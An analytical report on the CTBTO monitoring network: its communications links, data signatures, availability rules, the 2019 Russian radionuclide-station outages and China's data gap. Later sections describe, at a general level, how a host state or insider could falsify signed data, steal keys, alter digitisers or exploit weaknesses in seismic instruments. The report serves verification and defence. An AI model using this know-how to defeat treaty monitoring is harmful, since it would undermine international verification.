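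Faults are also harder to trace. The GCI contractor maintains the interface with the subnetwork, but not the lines behind it. When data from one station stop arriving, the contractor can presumably see that the hub is still connected, but not whether the station has failed, a national line has broken, or someone at the hub has removed the data.

### What the network protects and what the signature protects

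The VPN protects data only between its two routers. The signature protects them from the digitiser to whoever checks them, even decades later.

If the station sends the toy readings 3, 9, 4 and 2 with their signature over an open internet link, an outsider can read or block them, but changing the 9 to a 4 makes the signature check fail. If it sends them over a VPN without a signature, the outsider cannot read or change them. But a technician at the station can change the 9 before it reaches the router, and the VPN will deliver the false reading like any other.

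| What happens | Effect of the signature | Effect of the VPN |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider reads the data on the way | None | Hides the contents |
| An outsider changes a frame on the way | Exposes the change | Rejects the packet |
| The host changes a signed frame before the router | Exposes the change | None |
| Someone alters the archive years later | Exposes the change | None |
| Someone jams or cuts the link | None | None; a back-up link may help |

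Signed data can be checked even if they travel over an insecure link. This is useful because some stations send data over what CTBTO calls "untrusted networks", such as radio links.

The host also has physical access to the network's equipment at the stations. The Secretariat has no staff at the remote sites and relies on the goodwill of local contacts, who inspect, reset and swap equipment on the contractor's instructions. If a host extracted the keys from a router, it could presumably connect to the network as that station, but it could not sign recordings without the key in the digitiser's token.

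Every member state may see the recordings, so keeping them private in transit matters less than keeping the rest of the traffic private. The Secretariat and station operators increasingly use the GCI to control stations remotely, and an eavesdropper who captured a password could do serious damage. Article II of the treaty also requires the Organization to protect confidential information.

Many people outside the Secretariat have some access, and an attacker could use any of their connections to get in. Station operators may connect from elsewhere through VPNs, and universities and companies working for the Organization get temporary access to station systems. Tsunami warning centres receive data through VPN links, and third parties keep their own equipment at some stations.

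CTBTO marks CD-1.1 as having no authentication in its list of the network's protocols. CD-1.1 frames can carry signatures, so this probably means that the sending and receiving computers do not log in to each other. If so, anyone inside the network could send false frames to the IDC, and only the signature check would expose them.

### When the link fails

TCP recovers from brief losses by numbering the bytes it sends and resending any that the receiving computer does not acknowledge. But it cannot recover data after an outage that breaks the connection. Its acknowledgements also show only that the bytes reached the receiving computer, where the receiving program may crash before storing them.

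CD-1.1 handles these cases with acknack frames. For example, a storm might cut the link after a station has sent frames 501 to 510, when the IDC has received only 501, 502 and 504 to 507. Once the link is back, the two sides compare lists, and the station resends 503 and 508 to 510 from its disk with their original signatures. Radionuclide stations use e-mail, and a mail server normally keeps a message and retries until the next server accepts it.

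Resending data requires spare link capacity. If a station produces 15 kilobits a second and its link can carry 60, the link has 45 to spare and can clear a one-day backlog in 24 × 15 ÷ 45 = 8 hours. If the link can carry only 20, the same backlog takes three days. CTBTO warns that delayed data can disrupt the regular flow, and wants the next network to give live data priority and have enough capacity for both.

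A station must be able to store seven days of data. This may not be enough, because the draft terms for the next network allow the contractor up to two weeks to respond to a fault at a remote site. A station with the minimum storage and no working back-up link could therefore lose a week of recordings even if everyone met their obligations.

### Three networks since 1998

The Organization has awarded three contracts for the GCI, each for about ten years.

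| Network | Contractor | Size | Daily data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1998–2008 | – | 210 satellite circuits and 6 satellites in 2007 | 8 GB in 2007 |
| Second, 2008–2018 | Psi-Sys | More than 210 sites in 2008 | 16 GB in 2008: 9 to Vienna, 7 out |
| Third, 2018–2028 | Hughes Network Systems | 273 sites in 2025 | 32 GB to Vienna in 2025 |

The first dishes went up in 1998, at the headquarters in Vienna and at a seismic station in Sonseca, Spain. The network began with three satellites for worldwide coverage and two more that made coverage of North America and Europe cheaper.

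CTBTO's *Migration of Global Communications Infrastructure complete* describes the move to the second network, which followed a change of contractor. Engineers had to install new equipment at more than 210 sites, including some in northern Greenland and on Rarotonga in the South Pacific, and point the dishes at different satellites. They finished in ten months. The second network had built-in encryption and authentication. IPS News later put the data collected at about 15 gigabytes a day. Its article is undated but was written while Ban Ki-moon led the United Nations, so no later than 2016.

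The CTBTO's licence application names Hughes as the contractor for the third network. Hughes (2018) announced that it had installed a network of about 260 sites for an unnamed multinational organisation with a European headquarters. The customer was almost certainly the CTBTO, since the network carried monitoring data from places such as Ascension, Easter Island and the Cook Islands. It combined satellite and land links, with mobile phone networks, VPNs or a second satellite service as back-up. At many of the hardest-to-reach sites, traffic switched automatically to a small second terminal when the main dish lost its connection.

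Recent figures for data volume are difficult to compare. The annual report gives an average of 36 gigabytes of data and products a day for 2025. That figure must leave out some of the outgoing traffic, because 1.8 terabytes a month through SeedLink alone would be about 60 gigabytes a day.

### Outages and audits

In its 2025 request to companies, CTBTO reported "rare, but significant" GCI outages that affected its operations. It gave no dates or causes, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was an attack. It also asked for better warning of disruptive maintenance and a way to reach the network team outside working hours, which suggests more ordinary causes.

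The Secretariat's internal auditors issued two reports in 2025 and had five more audits under way at year's end. The annual report's account of their work does not give the audits' scope or findings. Publishing details of a weakness could help an attacker, but states that depend on the network have reason to want to know that someone independent has tested it.

### The fourth network

The third contract ends on 30 June 2028, and the new contractor must have moved every site by then. On 30 May 2025 the Organization invited companies to express interest and describe their technology and pricing, as market research that did not commit it to buying anything. It also recruited a project manager, and expected to finish the terms of reference in early 2026 and request proposals soon afterwards.

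That request may have come late. In June 2026 CTBTO's *Global Communications Infrastructure IV*, the web page for the procurement, still listed only the 2025 invitation. In early December CTBTO's *Business Opportunities* listed one tender, for software licences. That list appears to include only open tenders, so CTBTO could have requested proposals and closed the request between those dates. It originally planned to sign the contract in 2027 or 2028. If the move takes ten months, as it did in 2008, a contract signed after August 2027 would leave too little time.

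The 2025 document sets out what the new network should do:

- It should keep every site connected more than 99.5 percent of the time, using different kinds of link so that one failure does not cut a station off.
- All stations, laboratories and national data centres should be able to switch to a back-up site if the IDC in Vienna is lost. The back-up site may itself move at any time, so the contractor must be able to set up the core services elsewhere quickly.
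- The contractor should control who has access, separate different kinds of traffic and watch for unexpected changes in the addresses of devices.
- The contractor must respond to faults in the core network within 24 hours and fix critical security weaknesses within 60 days.

Sixty days is a long time to leave a critical weakness unfixed in a network that carries commands to stations. The limit may exist because the equipment is remote and hard to reach, but contractors can usually update software without visiting.

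Suppliers' goods and services must originate in states that have signed the treaty. This rule excludes North Korea, India and Pakistan, but the 187 signatories include the United States, Russia and China, so it does little to reassure a state that distrusts a rival's equipment.

Money will also limit the design. The Organization froze its 2026 budget at the 2025 level, about $139 million at its fixed exchange rate. Its staff members Mfondoum, Linn and Saifulin describe balancing affordability, availability and security as the main problem in *Challenges of building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world*. They also recommend post-quantum encryption. Without it, someone could record VPN traffic now and decrypt it once advances in mathematics or computers make that possible. Passwords and station settings in that traffic might still be useful then.

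### Should the data go through low-orbit satellites?

Newer satellite networks, such as SpaceX's Starlink, use hundreds or thousands of satellites in low orbit, typically between 500 and 1,300 kilometres up. Araujo's conference poster *Next Generations of the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI)* proposes using these networks as the main link at selected stations, with a geostationary satellite or another link as back-up.

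The best-known advantage of low-orbit satellites is a shorter delay, which makes almost no difference to the recordings but would help engineers who control stations remotely. Their capacity matters more, because a link with 10 megabits a second to spare could clear the one-day backlog from the earlier example in about two minutes instead of eight hours. The terminals are also smaller and easier to install, and they work near the poles, where geostationary satellites cannot reach. The US National Science Foundation has tried Starlink at McMurdo Station in Antarctica.

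The objection to low-orbit networks is that one company usually owns the satellites, designs the terminals and decides where the service is available. That company, or the government that regulates it, could cut off a station or a whole region when the data mattered most. The GCI already depends on commercial firms, but a geostationary dish can be turned towards another operator's satellite, as engineers did in 2008. Moving to another low-orbit network generally means taking a new terminal to the site. The operator could block signed recordings but could not alter them without detection.

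More operators are entering the market. Canada has signed a $1.9 billion contract with Telesat for military communications in the Arctic (Jewett, *Telesat Expands Lightspeed Constellation for Arctic Military Satcom Program*, 2026). The European Union is developing its own network, IRIS², but manufacturers were still signing contracts for satellite parts in October 2026 (Jewett, *MDA Space to Build Antenna Subsystems for 66 IRIS² LEO Satellites*, 2026), so the network may not be ready when the GCI changes hands in 2028.

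A station that uses a low-orbit satellite link also depends on its host state, which has to license the terminal and could refuse or withdraw permission. The Organization told prospective suppliers that it was particularly interested in such licensing problems.

Araujo's combination is the most sensible choice for remote sites, provided the main link and the back-up belong to different companies, preferably under different governments. An ordinary geostationary satellite cannot serve as the back-up at the South Pole, so meeting this condition there would mean paying for two low-orbit services or keeping the existing research network as the second route.

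## How complete must the data be, and what happens when a host state stops sending them?

A signature does not help if the host state never sends the recording, so the Preparatory Commission also sets minimum figures for how much of its data each station must deliver and how quickly.

### What a station must deliver

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations must deliver at least 98 percent of the data due from them, and at least 97 percent of the data due must reach Vienna within five minutes of recording. These stations must also store at least seven days of data. Auxiliary seismic stations must meet the same percentages. The figures come from a Preparatory Commission document of May 1997, which Coyne and colleagues reproduce for each type of station.

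Radionuclide stations must deliver at least 95 percent of their data. They may be down for no more than seven days in a row and 15 days a year. The GCI has the strictest target, 99.5 percent.

| Requirement | Minimum | Shortfall it allows in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform data that arrive | 98% | 175 hours, or 7.3 days |
| Waveform data that arrive within five minutes | 97% | 263 hours, or 11 days |
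| Radionuclide data that arrive | 95% | 438 hours, or 18 daily samples |
| GCI connection | 99.5% | 44 hours |

If a satellite link fails for 44 hours, the station stores its data and sends them later, so they count as late but not as missing. A seismometer failure of the same length leaves no data to send and uses up a quarter of the station's yearly allowance for missing data.

The requirements also define an array as "mission capable" when enough of its sensors work for it to do its job. A seismic array needs 80 percent of its sensor sites, and a basic infrasound array needs three out of four. A host could therefore switch off two sites of a ten-site seismic array without changing the station's official status. The array would be less sensitive, though, because it picks out faint signals by combining recordings from many sites.

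### How the Secretariat counts missing data

Since 2013, data have had to meet certain conditions to be counted. *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015) explains that the Secretariat excludes waveform data if the digitiser has no input from the sensor or if the signal never changes. Radionuclide data count only after analysts at the IDC have reviewed and categorised them.

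Suppose someone unplugs a seismometer at six in the morning and reconnects it at noon, while the digitiser keeps signing and sending data. All 8,640 of the day's ten-second blocks arrive with valid signatures, but a quarter contain no ground-movement data. Availability for the day is 75 percent under the 2013 rule, but it would be 100 percent if the Secretariat counted every block that arrived.

The Secretariat's reporting software also separates authenticated from unauthenticated data, according to *State of Health Monitoring of the IMS Network* by Han, Campus and colleagues. If a station's signing token fails for three days in a 30-day month without interrupting transmission, all of the month's data arrive, but other states can confirm the origin of only 90 percent. The software reports timeliness, mission capability, gaps and constant values as well.

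When data stop, the station's operator must report the problem, find the cause and repair it, with help from Vienna if necessary. The first explanation of an outage therefore usually comes from people who work for the host state. The operator must also report any unauthorised access to the station.

### How well the network performs

The Secretariat sends member states a weekly summary of data availability, according to CTBTO's annual report for 2020. Public figures by station type are much scarcer, but Nikolova and colleagues published a full set for 2014, shown in the table converted into days.

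| Network | Required | Achieved in 2014 | Average missing per station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrasound | 98% | 97.68% | 8 days |
| Primary seismic | 98% | 95.70% | 16 days |
| Hydroacoustic | 98% | 88.78% | 41 days |
| Auxiliary seismic | 98% | 86.07% | 51 days |
| Radionuclide particles | 95% | 83.01% | 62 days |
| Radionuclide noble gases | 95% | 75.06% | 91 days |

No network met its target, though infrasound came close. The averages are a poor guide to a typical station's performance, because one long failure can sharply lower a small network's average. There are only eleven hydroacoustic stations, so one that sends nothing all year lowers their average by nine percentage points.

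The most recent published figure, from CTBTO's annual report, is that the GCI communications network was available 96.6 percent of the time in 2025, slightly less than the year before. That is about 298 hours of lost connection per site, nearly seven times what the target allows. CTBTO blames most of the shortfall on long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations. Excluding those sites, it reports an adjusted figure of 99.60 percent, which meets the target. The adjusted figure is a fair way to judge the contractor, who does not control a station's power supply, but analysts still go without data from a station that has no power.

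Even perfect availability would leave gaps in coverage, because 28 of the 321 planned stations had not been certified by the end of 2025. The availability percentages presumably exclude these stations.

The 2025 report also describes many ordinary faults. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support. CTBTO made urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or close to it, in countries including Australia, Canada, China, Japan, New Zealand, Russia and Spain. At Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, the northern cable of a hydrophone station still needed a repair ship, which CTBTO expected to send in 2026. Two auxiliary seismic stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation.

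Lightning is a common cause of downtime, according to CTBTO's *Fifth workshop on ims operation and maintenance, 3 to 9 october 2015* (2015). Paperwork can also delay repairs. Of the 89 host states, only 42 had a facility agreement or arrangement in force with the Commission at the end of 2025. These agreements exempt the Commission's equipment from taxes and customs duties, and their absence caused long delays and reduced the availability of data, according to CTBTO's 2020 report. A host could also deliberately keep a station offline by leaving a spare part in customs.

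### Why a yearly average can hide a test

A station that loses one hour of data in a year has an availability of 99.99 percent, well above the 98 percent requirement, but it would still miss a nuclear test conducted in that hour. At a station that only just meets the requirement, a randomly chosen hour has a 2 percent chance of being missing. That figure does not apply to a test planned by the host state, because the host chooses the hour.

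The radionuclide rules allow even more downtime. A station can be down for seven days in a row without breaking them, long enough to miss a plume from a short release, which may pass over in a day or two.

A better measure is how small an event the network could have detected at a given place and time. The CTBTO calculates this continuously for the primary seismic stations, using threshold monitoring. Kværna, Johansen and colleagues (2025) report in *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* that the results vary considerably by place and hour. Member states can look up hourly maps of the average and the worst case on a secure website. If one state suspects another of a test, it can check whether the network was unusually insensitive around the suspected site at that hour, and then ask which missing stations reduced the sensitivity. The maps cover only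 seismic detection, so they would have been little use in the best-known case of a host state that stopped sending data.

### Five Russian stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). The treaty bans nuclear explosions, not reactor accidents, but a radionuclide station will detect fission products from either.

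Russia had seven radionuclide stations in operation, but by 13 August only two were sending data to Vienna. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive material. The table compares the simulation with the outages, using dates from Webb, The Moscow Times (2019) and Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019).

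| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated plume arrives | On 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Still silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Still silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Still silent |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | Sending again |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | – | Sending again |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and sending the missing data. TASS quoted him praising the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation". But on the same day Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business and that Russia did not have to send the data at all.

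Many outsiders did not believe the official explanation. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's engine. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna, told DW that the stations might have been switched off because they lay in the path of air from the accident. That would explain Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, which stopped at about the time the plume would have arrived and were the last to return, but not Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, unless Russia was being very cautious or had some other reason to cut it off.

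Member states could use the recovered data to test the official explanation. A network fault stops a station from sending messages but not from pumping air. If the network was the only problem, the stations should have kept sampling and later delivered daily spectra and airflow readings for all the missing days. Any remaining gap would point to a different cause. But Russia had about a week to look at the results before anyone else did.

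Cutting off the radionuclide stations did not hide the accident. Four other stations in the monitoring network had detected the explosion, The Moscow Times reported. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute argued that the network is too dense for any one country to hide an event by withholding data. His argument is more convincing for tremors and sound, which spread in every direction, than for radioactive material, which drifts with the wind. According to a model that DW described, the cloud travelled almost entirely over Russian territory, so stations elsewhere had little chance of identifying what was in it.

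Much of the missing information came from Russia. Its weather service, Roshydromet, had already reported radiation up to 16 times normal in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Later in August it listed strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 among the materials detected there. These isotopes showed that the accident involved nuclear fission, as Pollack (2019) noted in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, but little else about the engine. Readings from several stations over several days might have revealed more.

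### China's missing year

Data from China's stations stopped for much longer, with less publicity. In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of frequently blocking the flow of data from its monitoring stations to Vienna. The CTBTO, however, said that data from China's five certified stations had stopped in 2018, after testing and certification, and resumed in August 2019 once the two sides had agreed on contracts for operating the stations.

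These contracts pay operators to run and maintain stations after certification. In 2020 they covered 183 facilities and cost about $19 million, according to the CTBTO's annual report for that year. A disagreement over money and terms could therefore plausibly cause an outage, but a host can also prolong negotiations if it wants to withhold data. The CTBTO explained what ended the interruption, but that doesn't rule out other motives. The gap also lasted so long that it provides little evidence about any particular day. A cut that begins two days after an explosion is much more suspicious than one that begins with a contract dispute and lasts for months.

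### Is sending the data voluntary?

Ryabkov argued that handing over data from national stations is "entirely voluntary for any country". A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that it was "not binding", partly because the treaty was not fully in effect, as Finnegan (2019) reported in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*.

The treaty's wording supports them. Article IV, paragraph 3(b) requires "each State Party" to provide data from its stations in the monitoring system, and the ban on interference in paragraph 6 also applies to "States Parties". No state is a party until the treaty takes effect.

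But a legal duty could also come from Russia's facility agreement with the Commission, which has been in force since 27 December 2006, according to the CTBTO. Such agreements formalize provisional operation and bind the host whether or not the treaty takes effect. Whether this one obliges Russia to send data without interruption depends on its wording. The spokesperson's answer suggests that the CTBTO either did not think the agreement imposed that obligation or preferred not to quarrel publicly with a host whose help it needed.

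Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect. A short interruption after a missile accident would hardly do that, though cutting off data to hide a nuclear test might. Ryabkov was probably right that the test-ban treaty itself did not yet oblige Russia to send the data, but he went too far in calling this "entirely voluntary", because Russia had signed a separate agreement about its stations.

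Ryabkov also argued that the CTBTO's mandate covers nuclear tests, not the development of other weapons. He described the mandate fairly, but this is a poor reason to stop sending data. An air filter collects whatever is in the air, and other states cannot know whether the material came from a test or an accident until they see the measurements. If a host could withhold data whenever it declared that no test had taken place, it could also withhold them after a test.

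In practice, states send data because they want to keep the system going. Russia has kept sending data despite withdrawing its ratification in 2023. It announced in 2024 that it still took full part in the work and had completed its share of the monitoring network, according to JIIA's *Preserving the Nuclear Test Moratorium at the NPT Review Conference* (2026).

### What would change once the treaty is in force

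Once the treaty is in force, a host that deliberately cut off its data would clearly violate paragraph 3(b). It might cite its right to protect sensitive sites, as Russia could have done for its missile. But if that right let a host withhold station data at will, paragraph 3(b) would require very little of hosts.

The remedies are slow and depend partly on the host. If a station breaks down, the head of the Secretariat can arrange temporary cover for up to a year, renewable for another, but only if the states directly affected agree and the Executive Council approves.

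A state that suspects a test can ask the Council to obtain an explanation. The Council has 24 hours to pass on the request, the accused state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to deliver the reply. After those four days, almost no xenon-135 would be left. The procedure covers only possible breaches of the treaty's basic obligations, above all the ban on nuclear explosions, so the requesting state would have to connect the outage with a suspected explosion and not just complain about missing data.

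The same difficulty arises when a state requests an on-site inspection. The request must be based on information from the monitoring system, technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, or both. A gap in one station's data would probably not be enough by itself, but the case would be much stronger if a neighbour's seismometer had also recorded an unexplained tremor.

### How much does silence prove?

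Some governments treat missing data as a warning in itself. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine concerned about lack of data after radioactive incident in Russia* reported that Ukraine expressed concern in 2019 about the lack of data from the Russian stations. The usual reply is that a deliberate gap looks like an ordinary fault. How much an outage proves depends largely on how often the station fails for innocent reasons.

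Suppose a seismometer in a neighbouring country has recorded a suspicious tremor, and analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that it was a nuclear test. They then learn that the nearest station in the suspected state sent no data at the time. Assume that a state carrying out a secret test would cut off the station half the time, and that the station is normally silent 5 percent of the time. Silence is then ten times as likely with a test as without one (50 ÷ 5). This raises the odds of a test from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 53 percent.

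| How often the station is silent anyway | How much more likely silence is after a test | Probability of a test, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 25 times | 74% |
| 5% of the time | 10 times | 53% |
| 17% of the time | 3 times | 25% |

The 50 percent is an assumption, but the pattern holds for other values. The same outage is much stronger evidence of a deliberate cut at a reliable station than at one missing 17 percent of its data, as the average radionuclide station was in 2014. High availability therefore makes deliberate cuts easier to recognise, as well as giving analysts more data. A state planning a test could exploit this by letting its station break down often in the years beforehand.

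The example also shows why an outage on its own is weak evidence of a test. If analysts had seen no tremor and thought the chance of a test that day was one in 10,000, an outage at the 5 percent station would raise it only to about one in 1,000. If they treated every such outage as a sign of a test, they would raise hundreds of false alarms for every real one.

Several outages at once are harder to explain by bad luck. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the odds for the Russian stations. According to Pollack's summary, five of them were extraordinarily unlikely to stop independently within days of each other, and even less likely to do so just after a nearby radiological accident.

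By a rough calculation, if each of seven stations is independently silent 17 percent of the time, five or more will be silent together on about one day in 450. If the figure is 5 percent, this happens on about one day in 166,000. It is rarer still for all five to stop within four days of each other.

Such calculations rule out five separate accidents, but not a single accident that affected all five stations. Stations that share a national network can lose their connection together, which is roughly what Russia claimed. The timing counts against that explanation, because a single network fault would normally cut off the stations at the same moment. These stopped on at least two different days, three of them within a day of the plume's expected arrival. Ryabkov also insisted that Russia was free to withhold the data, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was trying to send them.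 Russia probably cut off at least some of the stations deliberately, although nobody has publicly proved it.

Accidental failures may become harder to tell from deliberate ones. In September 2025, CTBTO staff members Perez Campos and Grobbelaar warned in *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment* that equipment at many stations had reached or was nearing the end of its service life, that spare parts were running low, and that there was "a critical funding gap". They listed simultaneous failures among the main risks, because many stations are of similar age or stand in similar environments. If stations of the same age start to fail together for ordinary reasons, a host state that cuts off several at once will be able to blame equipment failure more believably.

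## Can correctly signed data still be false?

A false recording with a valid signature passes every signature check in Vienna. It also leaves no gap in the data, whereas everyone can see the gap when a host country stops sending.

Correctly signed data can be false without any forgery, as the toy readings show. Suppose the ground moves by 3, 9, 4 and 2, but a faulty sensor passes 3, 4, 4 and 2 to the digitiser. The digitiser computes the hash, 31, and the token signs it with the private key, which gives the signature 4. The forger in the earlier example needed this signature but could not calculate it. Here the station's own token produces it, so the record has a valid signature even though its second reading is wrong.

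Arms controllers use "authentication" for two separate tasks, checking data and checking the equipment that produced them. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) defines authenticating data as establishing that they came from the specified equipment in the right period and that nobody altered them afterwards. Signatures establish much of this, but they do not show that the equipment reports accurately.

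A University of Oslo thesis, written while the Preparatory Commission was setting up the network, presented working software that lets a station receive and carry out signed commands. It also analyzed threats to the whole security design and concluded that the design dealt with most of them, but that physically securing the sensors might cause problems.

### Disturbed sensors and false inputs

The signature does not protect anything before the digitiser. A sensor may be damaged or badly installed, something nearby may be shaking the ground, or the signal reaching the digitiser may not come from the ground.

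If a seismometer loses half its sensitivity, it records every wave at half its true height. Because magnitude scales are logarithmic, event magnitudes calculated from its data are about 0.3 too low.

The basic defence is a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. According to Sandia National Laboratories, waveform stations report the switch's position continuously, while radionuclide stations send a message only when it changes. Continuous reporting is presumably safer, because if a message about a change goes missing, analysts may assume that nobody opened the door.

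The CD-1.1 format can carry other warnings too. The Güralp Systems manual lists status bits for a broken seal and for equipment that someone has moved. It also lists bits for a dead sensor, zeroed data and a signal too strong for the digitiser to record fully, but marks all three "not used". With that equipment, the recipient has to spot a dead sensor from the samples.

A switch on a door detects only whether that door has been opened. Seismic arrays are spread over open country. At the station described in CTBTO's *PS23, Makanchi, Kazakhstan*, for example, the central recording building is about 25 kilometres from the middle of the array. Locks can protect the vaults, but vibration can reach a seismometer through the surrounding ground without anyone opening a vault. This is probably part of the reason for the concern expressed in the Oslo thesis.

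Calibration detects some problems that the switches miss, because a damaged sensor responds wrongly to the known signal. Herrington and colleagues used a stricter method when preparing American stations, placing a calibrated sensor beside the station's own. Both sensors are exposed to the same ground movement, so their recordings should agree in strength and timing.

But sensors are calibrated only occasionally, so calibration can miss a disturbance that is corrected before the next test. The methods also still need work, particularly for infrasound. *Advancements in Quality Assurance for the Comprehensive Nuclear-test-ban Treaty International Monitoring System* describes the remaining calibration problems and a quality programme that the Secretariat has been building with outside specialists since 2011.

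### Equipment altered before installation

A digitiser altered before delivery would sign false data with a genuine key, even behind a locked door, and set off no alarm. Testing is the main defence. Herrington's team fed digitisers a standard voltage to check their sensitivity and a GPS-synchronised signal to check their timing. The Secretariat then watched some stations run for at least three months before certifying them. Its on-site tests included parallel recording, which presumably means comparing the station's output with a separate recorder's.

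These tests were designed to find faulty equipment. Equipment that somebody has altered on purpose might behave correctly whenever it is being tested.

*Defining the Questions*, by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, lists other ways to gain confidence in equipment. The parties can design it together, publish the full design, take a unit apart, or keep an unbroken record showing that nobody has touched it. The paper addresses a harder problem, measuring nuclear warheads with equipment that the host supplies and that can never leave the country once it has recorded secrets. Test-ban stations record nothing secret, so inspectors could in principle examine the actual device.

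Random selection helps when they can't. The host presents several supposedly identical units, and the inspectors choose one to install and another to take apart. Suppose there are ten digitisers and the host has altered five. The altered units escape notice only if the inspectors install an altered one and dismantle a clean one:

5/10 × 5/9 = 28 percent

The host also runs a 50 percent risk that the inspectors dismantle an altered unit and expose the scheme. Altering only one unit cuts both the risk of exposure and the chance of success to 10 percent. This holds only if the examination would find the alteration, which is an optimistic assumption for a modern chip.

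It also assumes that nobody swaps the units after inspectors choose them. Hauck and colleagues found in research on stage magic that people often miss a change they are not watching for, and that hurried people tend to take whatever is most convenient. They recommend sealing each unit in a tamper-evident container as soon as the inspectors choose it. They also point out that confidence in the whole system is the product of confidence in each part. An inspector who is 90 percent sure of each of the design, the delivery and the seals should be only 73 percent sure of all three together.

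In practice, people from the host state do much of the work on a station. When the organization sought a contractor to upgrade the infrastructure at a seismic station in Norilsk, in Arctic Russia, only Russian suppliers could bid, according to CTBTO's *Design, Upgrade of Infrastructure and Support Services for IMS Primary Seismic Station* (2024). The winner also had to get permission from the station's operator to enter the site. There may be good practical reasons for this, and nothing suggests that anyone misused the arrangement. But it means a state worried about Russian tampering has to rely on the Secretariat's checks after the work is finished.

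### Stolen keys and dishonest operators

Someone who steals a station's private key can sign invented data without going near the sensor. Until somebody discovers the theft, recipients cannot tell the thief's signatures from the station's. Requiring several officers to approve a key does not help, because the stolen key is the genuine one they approved.

A dishonest operator can get into the vault without stealing anything, because operators have keys and good reasons to open it. They also write the first explanation of any alarm. Analysts can compare alarms with maintenance reports, but frequent visits make an alarm less informative. If staff open a vault on 50 days a year, a routine visit has a 14 percent chance of falling on the day of any given event.

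Visits by the Secretariat are a stronger check, since its experts can compare the station with the station's certification documents, which include maps, wiring diagrams, an inventory and a description of the alarms. The experts will find a permanent change, such as an undeclared device on a cable. They are unlikely to find something that the operator installed for one day and removed, especially as they presumably have to arrange their visit with the operator.

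### Do hacked seismometers matter here?

Michael Samios of the National Observatory of Athens and colleagues began studying security weaknesses in seismic instruments after a security incident at one of their own stations, and published their study in 2021. *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (Seismological Society of America, 2021) describes how they tested several brands of instrument on their networks, using the default settings. They intercepted unencrypted data, recovered usernames and passwords from some devices, and disabled devices by flooding them with traffic. The falsified waveforms that GCN reported came from a later laboratory experiment that is not in the published paper.

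Samios and colleagues' most dramatic result was altering data as it travelled through SeedLink. They did not test the IMS, and this result would not carry over to it directly. If a test-ban station signs its data at the digitiser and sends it through an encrypted tunnel, both the signature and the tunnel protect against such changes. Users who fetch recordings from Vienna through SeedLink have weaker protection, because SeedLink presumably does not carry the station's signatures, and they have to trust the IDC and the link.

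The passwords are more worrying because someone who can log in to an instrument could change its clock or sampling rate, according to GCN. If the instrument then signs what it records, the signature will be valid even though the data are wrong. The study does not show that any test-ban station has this weakness, but signatures would not protect a station that did.

Newer evidence concerns Güralp, which also makes equipment for the test-ban network. CISA's *Güralp Systems FMUS Series and MIN Series Devices (Update A)* (2025), a warning from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported that every version of two Güralp product lines accepted remote commands without a password. An attacker could change the settings, manipulate data or reset the device. CISA rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and said that Güralp had not responded to its attempts to coordinate. CISA knew of no attacks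 that had used the flaw. The warning does not mention test-ban stations, and its main advice is to keep such devices off the public internet. The private network largely does this already, but that would not protect the devices from an insider.

### Checking a station against the Earth

Sandia's slides describe a "two-factor approach" to all of these problems. The first factor is data surety, which covers locks and alarms, signatures, and signed commands. The second is geophysical analysis, in which analysts watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. The two work well together because they fail for different reasons. Someone who stole a station's key could sign false data, but the key would not let them change what seismometers in other countries record.

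Suppose a state sets off an underground explosion at noon and makes its own station, A, report no signal. Stations B, C and D are in three neighbouring countries. For simplicity, assume that the first waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and that their height falls with the square of the distance. Background noise is 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) high everywhere, and analysts can see a signal if it is at least twice as high as the noise.

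| Station | Distance | First wave arrives | Expected height | Reported height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the testing state | 400 km | 12:00:50 | 40 nm | Noise only, 1 nm |
| B | 800 km | 12:01:40 | 10 nm | 10 nm |
| C | 1,200 km | 12:02:30 | 4.4 nm | 4.4 nm |
| D | 1,600 km | 12:03:20 | 2.5 nm | 2.5 nm |

The analysts first use only the arrival times from B, C and D to work out where and when the event happened, and place it 400 kilometres from station A at noon. They can then calculate that A should have recorded a wave 40 nanometres high at 50 seconds past noon, but A's signed record shows a wave only 1 nanometre high.

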